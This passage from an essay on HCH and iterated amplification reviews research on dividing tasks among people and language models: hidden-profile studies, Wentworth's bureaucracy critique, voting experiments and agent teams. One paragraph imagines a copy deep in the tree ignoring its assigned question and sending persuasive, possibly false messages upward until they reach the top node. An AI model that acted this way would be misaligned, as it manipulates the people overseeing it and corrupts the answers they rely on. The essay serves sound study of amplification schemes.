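Correa and colleagues (2023), in *Humans Decompose Tasks by Trading Off Utility and Computational Cost*, tested whether people choose subgoals in this way. They gave 806 people tasks on 30 randomly chosen networks of connected points. Their choices fitted the theory that people divide a task to save planning effort while still doing it well. The choices best matched a simple rule of picking points that lie on many of the shortest routes, as the bridge does.

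This is encouraging for HCH where the connections are already known. The sun's age was a bridge between physics and biology in this sense, and someone who already knew how ideas in both subjects were connected might well have picked it as a subgoal. But in an experiment, the experimenter fixes the network's connections and destination in advance. Hugh has to find out how identity and punishment are connected while he is dividing the question. The people in Ought's experiments didn't know the connections in advance either, and they had trouble finding good divisions.

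### Hidden profiles

Suppose three friends are choosing between two flats. The first flat has six advantages, and each friend knows about a different two of them. The second has four advantages, which all three friends know about. Each friend counts two advantages against four and prefers the second flat. If all the advantages matter equally, the first flat is better, but the friends can discover this only by pooling what they know. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

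Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the candidate the researchers had designed to be best. When the researchers divided the facts to make a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate, although the four members together still had all the facts and could say whatever they liked.

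*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all knew every fact. Groups with a hidden profile mentioned far more of the facts everyone shared than of the facts only one member had, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups that brought up more of the unshared facts made better decisions. Communicating by computer rather than face to face made no difference, which suggests that HCH's reliance on text is not in itself the problem.

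Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each of four people has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. The same imbalance is extreme in HCH, because every copy knows what Hugh believed at the start, while only one copy may know a new finding.

People also tend to keep their initial preference, even after hearing all the facts. *Gender, Hidden Profiles and the Individual Preference Effect* pools nine studies by one team on this tendency in individuals' decisions. Sharing all the facts is therefore not enough if the person weighing them has already made up their mind. In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) distinguish how a group discusses information from how it processes it, and argue that both can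 suffer from too little intensity or too much bias.

Hidden profiles are probably the closest thing to a test of isotropy in people. A friend who knows that the first flat is quiet can't tell from their own list that this matters to the decision, because it matters only in combination with advantages that the other two friends know about. Similarly, the sun's age mattered to natural selection only through other beliefs. The groups usually fail even though their members together hold every fact they need.

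The test is easier than an open question in one way. Every fact is clearly about one of the options, so nobody has to connect seemingly unrelated subjects. The researchers have also chosen the facts in advance, which Schwartz warned about. Since the solution usually comes from adding up good and bad points, a hidden profile tests isotropy much more than it tests the Quinean claim.

HCH also differs from these groups in ways that help it. Group members are different people who may want to agree with one another or avoid looking foolish, and because they talk freely, the discussion drifts towards information they all have. Hugh could instead ask each copy to list everything it found about each flat, then give the combined list to a fresh copy with no earlier preference to defend. With ten advantages to count, that would almost certainly work. Structured discussion does lead real teams to share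 more information. But asking for everything is useful only while somebody can read the replies. In the robbery case, four branches with five considerations each already gave the top node more combinations than it could examine.

How well groups with a hidden profile perform also depends on what they are compared with. They do badly compared with fully informed groups, but a member who decided alone, before any discussion, would usually choose wrongly too. *Process gains in group decision making* therefore treats hidden profiles as tasks on which groups could outperform individuals, and uses members' decisions before discussion to estimate the success rate without any group process. For HCH, the fully informed group corresponds to one Hugh who has read everything the tree has found. That comparison is fair for a small tree, but reading everything found by a tree with a billion nodes would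 take Hugh much longer than a human lifetime.

### Wentworth's argument from organisations

Wentworth thought Ought's results were predictable from ordinary working life. In a 2022 essay he described as an uncharitable rant, he renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and argued that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly humans divide intellectual work.

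He doesn't think selfishness is the main cause, because he worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share the same goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. He thinks there are few good places to divide a problem, and that a manager who doesn't know a subject can't tell who has done good work in it. A commenter who had worked on devices that combined lasers and software described a case of isotropy in an engineering team. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with the laser was to change the algorithm, so team members had to keep explaining their parts to one another until they understood much of the same material. The commenter thought that replacing ten such people with a hundred, each with a tenth of the time, would wreck the project.

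Wei Dai replied that economists mostly attribute organisations' inefficiency to their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that people need ways to transmit information even when they share goals. Another commenter described a shared house whose members spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating which activities were safe enough. They solved this by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, but the price still helped because they could see from it how bad a risk would be for the others.

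Shah gave two more reasons why HCH might do better than a firm. Identical copies would have less office politics, and they would need to work out a good procedure only once, whereas a firm has to train every employee. Another participant argued that a careful person could devote over 99% of the tree to checking. Many teams could take different approaches to the original question and criticise one another's work, as scientists do. On this view, everyone agrees that HCH would be as wasteful as the comparison with a bureaucracy suggests, but the comparison doesn't show that its answers would be wrong.

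Wentworth replied that some work can't be delegated. Someone who can't tell an expert from a well-regarded fraud probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either, and asking more copies leaves the same problem. He also objected to answering each difficulty by saying the humans can just adopt some policy. If there are many such policies, HCH works only for a person who thinks of all of them, and its defenders should list them in advance. The objection applies to the rules that fixed the robbery case on its second run, since Hugh would have had to know to adopt them.

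Those rules also carry a risk. Wentworth imagined a copy far down the tree that ignores its own question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, each copy passes it up, whether or not it is true. In a very large tree, there would be many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top. Suppressing unexpected remarks would reduce this risk, but it would also lose findings like the one about identity.

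The dispute is partly about scale, and the two sides are closer on small groups. Wentworth expected a small team of his own copies to do much better than he would alone. He thought a larger group would basically do fine too, but mainly because it would not use very many of its members. He added that most people probably think a bureaucracy of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong. The experience of firms therefore seems a good reason to doubt that a larger tree is automatically better. It is a weaker reason to expect a tree that uses most of its labour for checking to fail, because no firm could afford to work that way.

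### Questions with known answers

Almost all the questions in these experiments had answers the researchers already knew. The relay used mathematical puzzles. Six of the seven Mosaic sessions used reading comprehension, and Ought's update doesn't specify the seventh. In the later experiments, the questions were about what critics thought of albums and films. Some of the claims touched on moral subjects, such as whether a film took a progressive stance on gender relations, but the judges had to say what the review implied, not which stance was right. In the hidden-profile studies, the researchers chose the facts so that one option was best.

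The same people would probably find an open moral question harder, because teams share information better when they can demonstrate that an answer is correct, and they couldn't do that for such a question. The question would probably also need a deeper tree than the two levels of argument in Ought's film experiment, and more than 90 seconds or ten minutes of each person's time.

Researchers could run an experiment without an answer key. They could give the whole robbery case to some volunteers and split it among others, then show the person at the top of each tree the findings that never reached them and count how often the verdict changed. Nobody seems to have tried this with people.

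## Experiments with language models, whole and divided

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Researchers can run thousands of identical copies, and no copy has a record of what the others have done. These copies are the closest working analogue of the nodes in HCH. An undivided model is also relevant to the argument, because Fodor doubted that anyone would soon build a machine that draws on all the information it has.

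### How a model uses what it has read

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. A mechanism called attention compares the latest token with every token so far and gives each comparison a score. It then turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into weights:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 give weights of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The model mixes information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights, and repeats this with new scores in each of its many layers.

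In the standard design, every part of the text gets a weight above zero, so the model rules out nothing in advance. It achieves isotropy by brute force, comparing every pair of tokens. A text of 100,000 tokens contains about five billion pairs, but each comparison is simple and computer chips can do huge numbers of them at once. The model's general knowledge lies outside the text, spread over billions of numbers that were adjusted in training and that nobody sorted by subject.

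Attention also bears on Fodor's doubt that local computations could explain why a windless day complicates a plan to sail but not a plan to drive. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer adjusts the list using the surrounding text. The same sentence about the wind therefore gets different numbers in the two plans, although every operation is simple arithmetic.

A language model can have access to a whole text and still use it poorly. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) found that answers from GPT-5, an OpenAI model from that year, got much worse as texts grew longer. The decline was steepest when the answer depended on many parts of the text together.

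### Whether models solve the frame problem

In 2010 the philosopher Richard Samuels wrote that no remotely plausible account of human reasoning used neural networks, the kind of system on which language models are built. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, quotes this to show how much has changed. He asked a model what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. The model predicted that the table would tilt and the roll would move towards the lower side, although nobody had specified that gravity or the roll's shape was relevant.

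Rothschild argues that only systems trained extensively on language reason this broadly, and that they can because language is so compressed. Half a minute of low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as all of *War and Peace*. A sentence keeps the facts people care about and drops the rest, which leaves far fewer possibilities to reason about. This fits Carruthers's suggestion that language brings together thoughts about different subjects. Rothschild's argument is less reassuring for HCH, because a node has to decide which details to drop before it knows what the other nodes care about.

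Philosophers disagree about what the models' success means. Some hold that only a living being with a body can pick out what is relevant. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that they must accept either that models can make sense of things without a body or that using language this well doesn't require making sense of things. By contrast, *What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that no framework in cognitive science has yet resolved the problem of relevance. Its main target is active inference, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input and acts to make the predictions come true.

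Both could be right, since one is about what machines can do and the other is about what anyone can explain. As developers trained networks on text to get better at prediction, the networks also became able to pick out relevant facts, though no one had discovered a rule for relevance and programmed it in. So engineers seem to have largely got around the frame problem without solving it as Fodor posed it. His "First Law", which was about understanding, has held up better than his pessimism about machines.

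Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested models on the frame problem. Oka asked each model to act as a city guide and gave it ten facts, such as that mimosa was in bloom in a park, a block of flats might collapse, and trains were running late. The task was to identify which facts mattered to someone walking to the library. Then Oka added that the path near the café had closed and that the visitor also wanted to take a train to a museum. A good answer now had to treat the late trains as relevant, though they hadn't mattered before.

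Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 models and marked the answers out of 60. Several of the commercial models consistently scored highly, while the scores of the small open ones varied. This is modest evidence that a model can work out the consequences of a change. But Oka wrote all ten facts into the question, which Schwartz warned experimenters tend to do, so the models had to sort a short list rather than search everything they knew.

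### The amplification experiments of 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tried iterated amplification on five small problems with exact answers:

- find where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of the same shuffle
- work out the value of a variable after a series of 64 assignments
- add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern
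- find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links
- find the root of the tree that contains a given point

A fixed program replaced the human who divides the questions. For instance, such a program could divide the question of where an item goes after 64 shuffles into two subquestions: where the item goes after 32, and then where an item in that position goes after 32 more. The model answered the subquestions and the program combined the answers. A second model learned to imitate the program, and the researchers trained the first model on the second's combined answers.

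At first the model answered at random. It began by learning the questions that needed no help. This made its answers to subquestions useful, so it could then learn slightly harder questions. It eventually learned all five tasks, almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. The fixed program needed to supply only tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers.

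Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments do not show whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. The experiments don't test isotropy either, because the model had access to all the facts of the problem whenever it answered a subquestion. Only the program that divided the problem lacked them. The trained model could also skip the division and treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues thought this flexibility was important because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

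### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with five or six discs, and almost never with more.

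Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a separate call to a small, cheap model for every move. Each call received a strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. For each move, the system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from faulty reasoning. The system made every move correctly.

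Voting made this possible. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. With voting at k = 3, the chance of error on each move falls to about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time.

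Each move depends on all the earlier ones, but only through the positions of the discs, which fit in a short message. Tasks like this divide well however long they are. The naturalist's chain of beliefs about the sun also had this property.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a strategy from having the insight to find one, and their system only carried one out. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide into such small steps, or for which finding the division would take too much computation. They also describe early trials in which models chose the division themselves, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. Multiplication is an easy case, though, as in Ought's example.

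Voting would help less with the robbery case. It works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. In the formula, voting lowers accuracy when p is below 50%, and at 40%, requiring a three-vote lead picks the right answer only 23% of the time. The errors also have to be largely unrelated, but nearly every copy of Hugh would say that the man of 70 is the same person as the robber, so a vote would have confirmed the reply that misled the top node.

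### Reading a long text in pieces

Zhang and colleagues' system leaves more of the division to the model. It stores the text outside the model, which at first is given only the text's length and a short extract. The model then writes code to look at parts of the text, send pieces to other models with questions about them, and combine the replies. This resembles the use of pointers in strong HCH, since the top model can work with a text it never receives in full.

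One test asked questions whose answers depended on nearly every entry in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 44, and the system with one level of helpers scored 56. Another test depended on nearly every *pair* of entries. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, while the system scored 58 with one level of helpers and 76 with three.

The result on pairs shows that a system can take account of almost every combination without any one part reading everything closely, which seems encouraging for a tree that has to combine scattered facts. But the question specified what made a pair count, so helpers could label the entries one by one and ordinary code could then go through the pairs. In the robbery case, nobody knew beforehand that the copy thinking about identity should label its finding as relevant to punishment.

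Zhang and colleagues also used a collection of hard problems whose parts depend on one another, which is closer to that difficulty. They ran a later model, GPT-5.2, alone, then inside the system, and then inside the system with hints about how to divide the problems. The percentages solved were:

| Subject | Alone | Divided | Divided, with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
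| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, the system did far worse than the undivided model until someone told it how to divide the problems, and then it did somewhat better. So these problems could be divided, but the model didn't find a good way to do it unaided. This supports Harth's suspicion that choosing the questions is much of the work. (The large gains in logic and chess may owe as much to being able to run code as to division.)

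More levels did not always help. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker open model, scored 48 on the list task with one level but 26 with two, below the 36 it scored alone. It often made mistakes in its code, and each extra level gave it more chances to do so. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other open models and found that deeper recursion made them send out redundant questions and lose track of the required format.

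*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a design even more like HCH. The model solves a subproblem in a fresh context and returns only the answer to the context that opened it. The paper represents this with a function Π that maps everything written so far to the part the model can currently see. One of its defining properties is Π(Π(x)) = Π(x), which means that applying Π again to the visible part doesn't bring back anything hidden. In a tree of copies, a parent therefore can't recover a child's unreported finding by rereading the reply and has to ask again.

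### Teams of agents

A model acts as an agent when it works in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. In one kind, the members worked alone and the system simply joined their answers. In the other three, the members talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and team, and gave teams and single agents the same total computation.

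The table gives the change in success rate compared with a single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's rate:

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

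Financial analysis is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. The Minecraft tasks, however, are short sequences in which each action depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one search and everyone could already see the inventory. The team then used much of its allowance on messages.

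Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to memory. A single agent keeps its whole history in view, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. This is Harth's translation problem, and in Minecraft it seems to outweigh any benefit of working in parallel. Each step in the Towers of Hanoi also depends on the last, but dividing that task worked perfectly. In that experiment, the researchers had worked out exactly what each message should contain and used as many calls as the task needed.

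Under the fixed allowance, a team of four got roughly as much computation as one agent, so each member could do less. An idealised HCH tree has unlimited copies, so these results are better evidence about real systems than about the ideal. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) also found that in teams building web applications, the computation used per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. It did not measure the quality of the work.

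By one estimate, coordination failures multiplied errors in the agents' work about 17 times when nobody compared the members' answers, but about four times when a coordinator did. The difference in final results was much smaller. On average, teams failed 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. If that pattern holds, dividing the work will help less as models improve, at least when computation is limited.

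### Judgements about a whole case

Some tasks require an impression of the whole, and spotting deception seems to be one of them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) divided questions between a model and people. This raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on questions that required a web search, 25 on reading comprehension and 18 on very hard academic questions, but did not raise it on three sets of questions about deception. Each figure is based on about 30 questions or fewer, but the contrast fits the case of the surgeon, where the moral reaction also depended on seeing the whole.

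In the later study by Shi and colleagues, the model stated the overall aim and explained how each subtask served it, but this didn't fully fix the problem. When people judged detailed plans by AI agents, they recognised 84.9% of the unsafe ones with this help and 89.7% without it. Accuracy on questions about bias and fairness rose by more than 30 points, but it rose as much when the model only showed people three possible answers. The gain may therefore have come from seeing the model's suggestions rather than from dividing the question.

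Shi and colleagues also included 800 questions about values and alignment, but they accepted only question sets with reliable reference answers, so these were not open questions in the sense that matters for HCH. None of these experiments compared a divided procedure with one long line of thought on an open moral question.

### From model calls to copies of Hugh

Nearly all the tasks had checkable answers, which the researchers used both to set up the division and to score it. Meyerson and colleagues knew the correct move at every step, so they could measure how often each model erred and calculate how many votes they needed. Hugh has no comparable record of correct answers to open moral questions.

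A model can also read in seconds a report that would take Hugh his whole 15 minutes, so a tree of models can pass longer messages before the node at the top runs out of time. These experiments therefore probably overstate how well HCH would work. But Hugh may be better than the models of 2025 at noticing that a finding about old friends matters to a prison sentence, and if so the experiments understate it. Either way, a tree of models would reach the models' judgement about the robber, while HCH is supposed to reach Hugh's.

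One advantage of testing models rather than people is that researchers can save the exact text a node had read and run the node again with a lost finding added. The model would start afresh each time, whereas a person might defend their first verdict. Researchers could therefore repeat the test on many moral cases, divided in many ways.
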